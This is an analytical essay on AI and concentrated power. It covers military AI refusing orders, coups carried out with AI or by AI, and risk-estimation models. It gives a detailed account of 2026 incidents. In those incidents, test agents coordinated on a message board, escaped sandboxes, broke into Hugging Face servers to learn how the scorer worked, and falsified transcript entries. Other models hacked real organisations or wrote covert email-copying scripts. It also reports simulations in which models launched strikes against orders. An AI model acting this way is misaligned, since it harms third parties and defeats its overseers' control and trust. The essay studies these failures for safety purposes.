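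In policing, AI has replaced some of the people who carry out surveillance, but few of those who make arrests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems under several kinds of government and finds that they share similar features, including excessive trust in automation, the merging of large databases and weak oversight. These features can strengthen coercion and weaken accountability even when the AI is neither advanced nor accurate, because an inaccurate system may still frighten people. Software can identify a protester from a photograph, but officers still have to make the arrest. Iran's rulers relied on force more than most governments did this year, and they used the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij to apply it.

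No public evidence shows that any government could hold its capital with machines alone. AI would probably first reduce the number of informers, analysts and planners a ruler needs, while soldiers and police would remain necessary. Their refusal to obey orders would still matter, but the government would know much more about which of them might refuse.

### Machines need people, and rivals have machines

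People supply nearly all the power, ammunition, spare parts and data centres that drones and their software need. Suppose a ruler replaces 10,000 guards with drones that 500 technicians maintain. Keeping 500 people loyal is much cheaper, but each technician has far more leverage than a guard had. Losing fifty technicians could ground part of the fleet, whereas losing fifty guards would have made little difference.

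That leverage depends on timing. A strike by technicians might take weeks to disable an automated force, while a coup can be over in a day. The need for maintenance is therefore more likely to stop a small group from ruling for long than from seizing power. It would be less of an obstacle if robots learned to do the repairs, but the group would still need advanced chips, and no ruler is close to controlling their whole supply chain, which runs through several countries.

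Other companies and states also have advanced AI, so exclusive access is hard to achieve. Because the Pentagon has eight other suppliers, one company is less likely to be able to coerce the American government. But competition gives little protection against an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A president who commands the army's machines would keep most of that advantage even if five companies made them and the opposition had an excellent chatbot.

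Foreign states might intervene. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Rivals would have to notice the attempt in time, and they might not care about a coup that threatened only the country's own citizens. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that states may want even their enemies to keep people in charge of weapons, since a fully autonomous arsenal could be more dangerous than a hostile general. It would be difficult to verify that people were still in charge. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions, but there is no comparable test of what an AI model will do in a war.

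### Should a military AI be able to refuse orders?

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, and governments to write this into their contracts. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no individual control enough of it to seize power.

Such refusals would have to be very reliable, because many machines may run the same model. Suppose an illegal order requires the cooperation of five commanders, and each independently has a 40% chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five units that run the same model will tend to obey or refuse together, so the model would have to refuse about 99% of the time to provide the same protection. This example somewhat overstates the protection human commanders provide, since officers watch one another and don't decide independently. Buying machines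 from several suppliers would make it less likely that they all obeyed, if the suppliers trained their models differently.

Fujimoto and Benz give the best-known example of useful disobedience. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he judged it false and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI system in charge of such weapons would allow anyone to disobey as Petrov did.

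An AI that can disobey might also attack against orders. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of twelve models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. These were games with older models and no real consequences, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would do this. They still show why designers should separate the ability to decline to fire, which is closer to Petrov's decision not to act, from the much more dangerous ability to ignore an order to stop.

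The main dispute of 2026 about AI and military orders began over a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain.

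The label rested on two laws, and courts have ruled differently under each. In August, a federal judge in California overturned the label under one law. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree.

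The majority's evidence included tasks that Claude had refused to perform. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter its government model after delivery. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. The ruling does not forbid suppliers from building models that refuse tasks, but it gives them a strong commercial reason not to.

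Both sides have a valid concern about concentrated power. The Pentagon fears a supplier that can change how military systems behave, and such a supplier could also give those systems a hidden loyalty. But if military AI does whatever the executive considers lawful, it replaces subordinates who might have refused an order.

A system that refused only unlawful orders may not satisfy both, even though the Pentagon asked for lawful uses, because people who seize power usually claim that the law is on their side. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had broken the law, but an AI in those soldiers' place would have had to decide that night whether to obey. Obeying whenever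 the law was unclear might have helped Yoon, while refusing in all such cases would give the company that trained the AI a veto over elected governments.

One way to avoid both results is to require a second human authority to approve certain orders. A system might refuse to move against a parliament, for example, unless the parliament's own leaders or a court approved. The AI would only need to recognise a short list of situations, not settle constitutional law, and the rule would restore a human check that automation had removed. But a government determined to have obedient machines could buy or train a model without the rule, so this protection works only if it is in place, and hard to remove, before someone wants to break it.

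### People who seize power with AI, and AI that seizes it

The four political conditions change in different ways depending on whether people or AI systems are seizing power:

| Condition | People seize power with AI | AI systems seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mass protest and strikes matter while people still do essential work | Depends on how many vital systems the AI can reach and people can still shut down |
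| Speed | The group must win before rivals respond or catch up | Speed helps the AI, but it could also wait if nobody noticed |
| Elite cohesion | Shrinks to the few who can command the AI, and they may fall out | Divided leaders are easier to play off against one another |
| Security-force loyalty | Becomes a question of whom the machines obey | Still matters wherever people hold the weapons |

Elite cohesion would still matter in a coup led by humans using AI, but among fewer people. If a president, a general and a company director seize power together, each has to worry that one of the others has a hidden way to command the AI. They might trust each other less than ordinary plotters would, because whoever controls the AI no longer needs the other two.

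An AI that tried to seize power today would need human soldiers to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973, when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende only six months after his coalition had increased its vote to 44%. An AI could conceivably organise something similar from a distance. But Allende fell because the armed forces turned against him, so the coup illustrates what an AI might achieve through soldiers and offers little evidence about whether it could do without them. To get soldiers to act, the AI would have to deceive them, pay them or find officers who already wanted a coup.

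*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian rulers less secure in the long run, because they control people partly through fear and can't imprison software or threaten its family. It concludes that "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty. This goes too far, since a ruler could retrain a disobedient system or switch it off, and a well-trained one might obey more consistently than any human guard. The paper is right that rulers' experience of managing ambitious generals would be of little use with AI. A general's motives are familiar, but no one can yet reliably tell whether an obedient AI will always obey or is obeying only because that serves its goals for now.

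A coup by people using AI can also turn into a takeover by the AI itself. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter suggests that a successful coup would at least be an encouraging sign that people can control AI, since the AI would have won power and handed it to the person who asked. Another argues that an attempted coup would make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. The second argument is stronger, because an AI that obeys during the coup may have no reason to disobey until later, when the ruler will have dismissed many of the soldiers and officials who could have helped to stop it.

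## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about how control fails?

No AI system has taken power, but in 2026 AI agents broke into computers that their developers had never meant them to access. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running programs and using websites. The harm from these break-ins was tiny compared with the fall of a government, but the evidence is unusually good because companies logged the agents' actions and written reasoning.

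### Three requirements

Bengio and colleagues name three things that a loss of control would require. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a disposition to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. With *P* for loss of control, *K* for capability, *D* for disposition and *E* for an enabling environment:

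*P* → *K* ∧ *D* ∧ *E*

The arrow points only one way because experts do not agree on what level or combination of capabilities would be enough. *K* combines several capabilities, including long-term planning, deception, evading monitors and copying oneself to new computers. *D* can arise because someone instructs a system to undermine control, or because training leaves it with goals its developers did not intend.

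In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

On 1 July, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts gave a more pessimistic assessment, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. A week later, a group of AI agents at OpenAI began attacking other systems without authorisation,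 which the company calls the first known case of its kind.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

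*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. On 8 July one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it, and within hours more than 50 had joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets.

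Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents later gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and linked it to the break-in the next day.

Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to the test. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. Early accounts had assumed that they were looking for the answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating,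 so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

Wijk and colleagues had to read more than a thousand very long transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its own graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different logs, but this needs to be settled because OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring what agents write.

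### The conditions that coincided

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that misled other agents. It discusses its own security and monitoring separately, but a fuller list has five conditions.

| Condition | In July 2026 | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents could find unknown flaws and combine them | The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone |
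| Training incentives | Training had rewarded some cheating and unofficial cooperation | Serious forms of both became more common during a training run behind the main model |
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board |
| Weak isolation | Sandboxes did not fully separate agents from one another or the internet, and usual safeguards were off | In later tests, the usual instructions and software could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
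| Late detection | Staff missed or misjudged signs from late May onwards | OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in |

The evidence on impossible tasks and safeguards comes close to an experiment because it compares similar models in different circumstances. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as any other task. The agents with easier tasks ran on the same models, so greater capability can't explain that gap, and capability alone was not enough to make an agent join.

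The hundredfold reduction is less certain. It comes from OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer. Even a hundredfold cut would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the message board. Like the instigator in Granovetter's riot, that agent mattered because hundreds of others could respond.

"Rare" also understates how often such behaviour occurred. As early as 8 May, an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get out of its sandbox, and within a week agents were leaving one another notes. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a message board that agents had improvised during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises OpenAI's failure to act on such signs.

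The five conditions also helped to cause one another. The internal model that drove the attack was trained while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. Weak isolation therefore gave the model the chance to learn the disposition that later made such isolation dangerous, and late detection allowed the training to continue. Treating the conditions as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of the intrusion.

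Nobody has yet tested which of these factors were necessary. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts of the training data. Removing training data would be like rebuilding Mackie's house without the flammable material and shorting the wires again to see whether it still burns.

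### Similar results by other routes

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* discusses this episode alongside OpenAI's. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, according to the Hindustan Times. People had connected these tests to the internet by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

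Human error spared Opus 4.7 much of what the agents at OpenAI had to do for themselves. Opus 4.7 may not have needed an unusual disposition either, since its task was to attack a company. In Mackie's notation, the incident is another route in *Y*, so closing the route that OpenAI's agents took would not have prevented it.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context, the text it could draw on as it worked. It never ran the scripts and did no harm. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in material such as web pages.

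### Loss of control or lax security?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls these events a "significant loss of control". He points out that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, and he thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

Whether he is right depends partly on the definition. OpenAI lost control by the UN panel's broad definition, because it could not reliably stop its agents while it did not know what they were doing. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on the day of the alert and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but did not shut down one related version until 29 July. By the stricter definition, this was a serious security incident and a partial warning rather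 than a loss of control.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blames the sandboxes' security, which he calls "extremely lax". He thinks the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. Both men's comments appear in Business Standard.

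The June alert is strong evidence for the charge of negligence. However, Misra's point about training explains where the agents' disposition came from, not whether they had one. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, so they were still misaligned. Stronger security may not be enough in future, since researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better controls.

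Better models alone might well have produced the same result a year earlier. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to such evaluations only after the intrusion, so it probably had no better protection in July 2025. Given the same test with the same impossible tasks, its July 2026 models might well have broken out then, whereas the models it actually had would probably have got stuck or lost track of the task. AI agents had already misbehaved before the intrusion. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

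Capability therefore best explains why the intrusion happened in 2026 rather than 2025, while security and monitoring better explain why it reached Hugging Face instead of ending with the June alert. These explanations use different causal fields, as those of the house fire did, and both can be true.

"Better models alone" is also ambiguous, because the training that made these models useful also made them persistent and cooperative. The internal model did much more of the damage than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of comparable scale in the same tests. In its investigation, OpenAI called the internal model the "highly-persistent internal model".

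Incident counts are weak evidence of whether control fails because of capability or for other reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. That was only about 8% more than the previous peak in March, although stronger models had appeared in between. But the totals depend on how many people use agents and report problems, and a trivial lapse counts as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

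### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional accident analysis looks for a broken component, so it can miss cases where nothing broke, such as when staff receive a correct alert and let the test continue. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a method for safety-critical industries that treats safety as a problem of control. Under STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and accidents happen when the controls meant to keep it there are inadequate.

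*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this approach to AI. Its basic model is a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out, the controlled process responds, and a sensor sends information back to the controller. In a heated room these are the thermostat, the valve, the room and the thermometer. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the thermostat gets a reading warmer than the room and closes the valve, so the room goes cold even though every part works as designed.

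Analysts use STPA, the associated technique, to look for such problems in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then draw the control loop. Next they ask which commands would be dangerous if given, withheld, mistimed or stopped too soon, and what could cause this.

The paper's worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages, with possible failures at each of the four points in the loop. For example, if the people under surveillance adopt new slang, the agents flag fewer messages, analysts conclude that the threat has fallen, and the agency reassigns some analysts to other work. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the agency now detects less and has fewer people to notice. The paper also discusses how such gradual degradation can end in a loss of control.

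By the same analysis, "late detection" in the OpenAI case came from a wrong picture of the process. The sensor worked on 27 June, and staff even identified the message board, but they treated the activity as part of a test that could safely go on. A different team had seen agents communicating in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They had the damaged service repaired and restarted the evaluations, although the agents still had the same reasons to cheat.

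OpenAI's new rule comes closer to fixing this because it changes what people do after an alarm. More alarms would not have fixed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued by default.

The paper covers only a simple loop and leaves systems with several AI agents to later work, so a group of 1,200 is far outside its scope. It does not try to solve misalignment, and it is unknown whether its method would work for far more advanced AI. STPA also shares a weakness with other multi-factor explanations. After any accident, an investigator can find some information that should have reached someone, and the method does not rank these gaps by how much they mattered.

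### Do capability thresholds measure the right thing?

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of them base precautions on what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" hacking ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development as well. Roughly, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

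OpenAI first applied the Critical label to a model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September, seven weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its technical report treats the break-in as proof that agents can attack "hardened production environments". The delay would be easier to understand if the threshold applies to a single model on a standard test, because the July attack involved hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. OpenAI believes this amplified their abilities far beyond those of any one agent.

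A rule that adds protection only after a model scores high on a test also comes too late to protect the test itself. To learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company runs it at full strength with some safeguards off. OpenAI's July intrusion and Anthropic's incidents all happened during tests.

A ban on selling dangerous models would leave the same gap. In September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway announced a declaration that calls for keeping systems off the market if they fail safety and control benchmarks. The benchmarks would usefully cover control as well as capability, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

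Companies still have good reason to base their precautions on capability thresholds, because capability is probably the easiest of the three requirements to measure. Disposition is harder to measure because models can now often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Companies also can't guarantee that an agent's environment will stay the same, since it can change in an afternoon if a manager gives the agent access to one more system.

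OpenAI's rules since July partly do this. They require the company to monitor the written reasoning of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. Capability is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to monitor, but it doesn't show whether the monitoring works. To test that, the company would have to stage a breakout and time how long its staff took to stop it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, similarly wants assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

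### Agents that take over the internet

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not devote more time to safeguards. The swarm would use a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software. His forecast is therefore multi-factor, with rising capability becoming dangerous because safeguards fail to keep up.

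The result could include attacks on power grids, water systems and banks, with billions of dollars in damage and some deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. A hostile swarm would be much worse than the CrowdStrike outage if it kept infecting machines as fast as people cleaned them, though it might not threaten humanity's survival.

That assumes the agents would try to take over the internet. In July they targeted systems that seemed useful for passing a test, though some began to collect passwords and access for the benefit of the group. To attempt a takeover, they would need a far broader aim than that, or a person directing them. It also assumes that defenders would respond slowly. Large companies such as Google could strengthen their protection, but hospitals, schools and water companies can take years to do so.

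The most disputed assumption is that nobody could switch the agents off. John Thickstun of Cornell University calls the scenario "completely unrealistic" at present, because the best models need huge data centres and few places could host them. Infected laptops could run malicious software but not the model controlling it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replies that an AI could get computing power from a cloud provider, by paying for it or by using a customer's without their knowledge. That would answer Thickstun's objection if the AI could find the money and the provider did not check who its customer was.

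The July agents never solved this problem. They used other people's computers as staging posts, but their models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. Agents could also stay where they were and try not to attract attention. The July agents went unnoticed for 11 days after the first message, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Staying hidden would be much harder during an attack on the whole internet, because the victims would be looking for its source. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did.

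## How much does the choice of model change the estimated risk?

Thickstun and Aguirre disagree about whether an AI could find enough computers to run on, which is one step in a takeover. An overall probability combines many such steps, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the estimate for any single step. Suppose four safeguards each have an independent 30% chance of failing. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8% if all four must fail, but 76% if any one failure is enough.

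### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
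|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
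| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He was also unsure of the estimate itself. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

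By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A few days later he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement gives no end date and does not refer to the six premises, so it isn't a direct update of the 5%.

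Carlsmith's first two premises look much more likely in 2026 than they did in 2021, because companies now compete to sell agents that plan over many steps. Treating both as certain and keeping his other numbers gives about 10%. But the other numbers might change too, since there would be less time to learn how to make these systems safe if they arrive early.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later corrected to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. This is close to Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two men had not used the same premises. No single one of these premises can change the answer very much. Even if one of the 40% premises were certain, the product would rise only to 13%.

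### The same formula with different numbers

Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version with three premises, which Nate Soares used when he reviewed the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave much higher probabilities:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
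| Dangerous versions disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both men multiplied three numbers, so the gap comes from what they think happens once capable AI exists, not from the formula. Soares thinks catastrophe would then be about 90% likely, and most of his hope for survival is that the AI will take longer to arrive than he expects, so his three-condition model behaves almost like a single-driver model.

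Soares and Carlsmith have the same dispute as Bostrom and Luuk, but express it as percentages. Soares thinks the main obstacle to taking over the world is how well an AI can think. Like Bostrom, he expects a good enough thinker to obtain whatever else it needs, and his example is an AI that designs microscopic machines to kill everyone at once. In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith wrote that stories of sudden domination are harder to tell without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking ability.

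### How splitting an event into stages lowers the estimate

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, because he had reached it by multiplying stages. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each stage, which multiplied to about a 2% chance overall.

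By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks that figure down into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Trump's nomination does not by itself discredit Silver's method, since events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty. But the markets' figure suggests that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low.

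Yudkowsky blames three habits for multi-stage estimates that are too low. People forget that passing the early stages is evidence about the later ones. They treat a stage as compulsory when there is a way around it. They are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Someone who never gives a stage more than 70% will report at most 34% for an event with three stages, 12% for one with six and 3% for one with ten, even if the event is nearly certain.

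Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people for later revival) would work. Kaufman agreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the estimation method.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and wrote his three-premise version partly to test it. If the number of stages had lowered his estimate, using fewer stages should have raised it, but he got about 5% again. The test is weak because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

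Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one assumes the earlier stages have happened. Guessing the final number directly isn't obviously safer because, as Carlsmith points out, an argument with few premises can hide how many things it requires.

### Survival has stages too

Soares had a more basic objection to lists like Carlsmith's. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he lists what has to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A leading developer needs enough time to make its AGI safe, which probably means it is years ahead of its rivals or they are all cautious. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under intense pressure. If any of these fails, the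 result is ruin, which he considered more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

A pessimist can also make survival look hopeless by adding requirements for it, just as Yudkowsky's sceptic can make catastrophe look impossible. If survival requires ten things to go right, and each has an independent 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival is 11%. With twenty such things, it is 1%.

Soares accepts that survival is more likely than the product of the separate steps' probabilities, because the steps all depend on how competently people deal with AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that humanity turns out to be competent. Each step has a 99% chance of success if it does and a 61% chance if it doesn't, so the average for each step is still 80%.

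| Steps that must go right | Survival if steps are independent | Survival if competence is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 46% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% |

The longer list hardly changes the second column, because nearly all the chance of survival comes from the competent world. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether we think people will act competently. Soares is pessimistic about this and cites the US government's early mistakes with COVID-19 testing and protective equipment. Those mistakes are evidence of incompetence under pressure, but the same government also paid for vaccines that arrived within a year.

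His list also leaves out a condition. A commenter called titotal pointed out that it assumes an early AI which turned against people would win. If that is a separate requirement, the structure is mixed:

ruin ↔ (*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ *F*₃ ∨ …) ∧ *W*

Each *F* is a failure on Soares's list, and *W* means that the AI can defeat humanity. If the probability of the bracket is 95% and the probability of *W* given the bracket is 50%, ruin is about 48% likely, however many failures the list contains. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that *W* is close to certain because human intelligence is so limited. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human skill at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case because its rules never change and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the physical world.

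*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that estimates can also mislead when they combine many ways for an event to happen. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance. The true risk is about 10%, but someone who rates each route at 5%, which still sounds modest, will report a total risk of about 40%.

### One project or many

The two structures can also apply at different levels. On one view, the risk from any single AI project is conjunctive, because a disaster happens only if the system has a reason to seize power, its developers fail to correct this, and the system gains both access to the outside world and enough ability to win. The same view treats the risk across projects as disjunctive, because people will build many such systems and only one has to cause a disaster.

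If 20 independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five projects, it is 23%. Someone who accepts this model has a strong reason to limit how many organisations can build the most capable AI and to look for safety methods that will still work on later, stronger systems.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers every system in use by 2070, so applying it separately to each of 20 projects would count the same risk repeatedly.

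Projects aren't independent either, because developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. If the 5% is the chance that a training method they all share is fatally flawed, then either every project is dangerous or none is, and the total risk is 5%. If 20 projects each had an independent 5% risk, the total would be 64%. Developers could also learn from experience, and if that made each project a tenth less risky than the one before, the total for 20 independent projects would be 36%.

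### When safeguards share a weakness

Dependence between safeguards usually raises the chance that they all fail together. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three at once in 5% of cases. If each still fails 10% of the time overall, each must fail about 5.3% of the time in the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then:

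0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

Records for any one safeguard would look exactly the same as before, but the combined risk is 50 times higher. Extra layers hardly help:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

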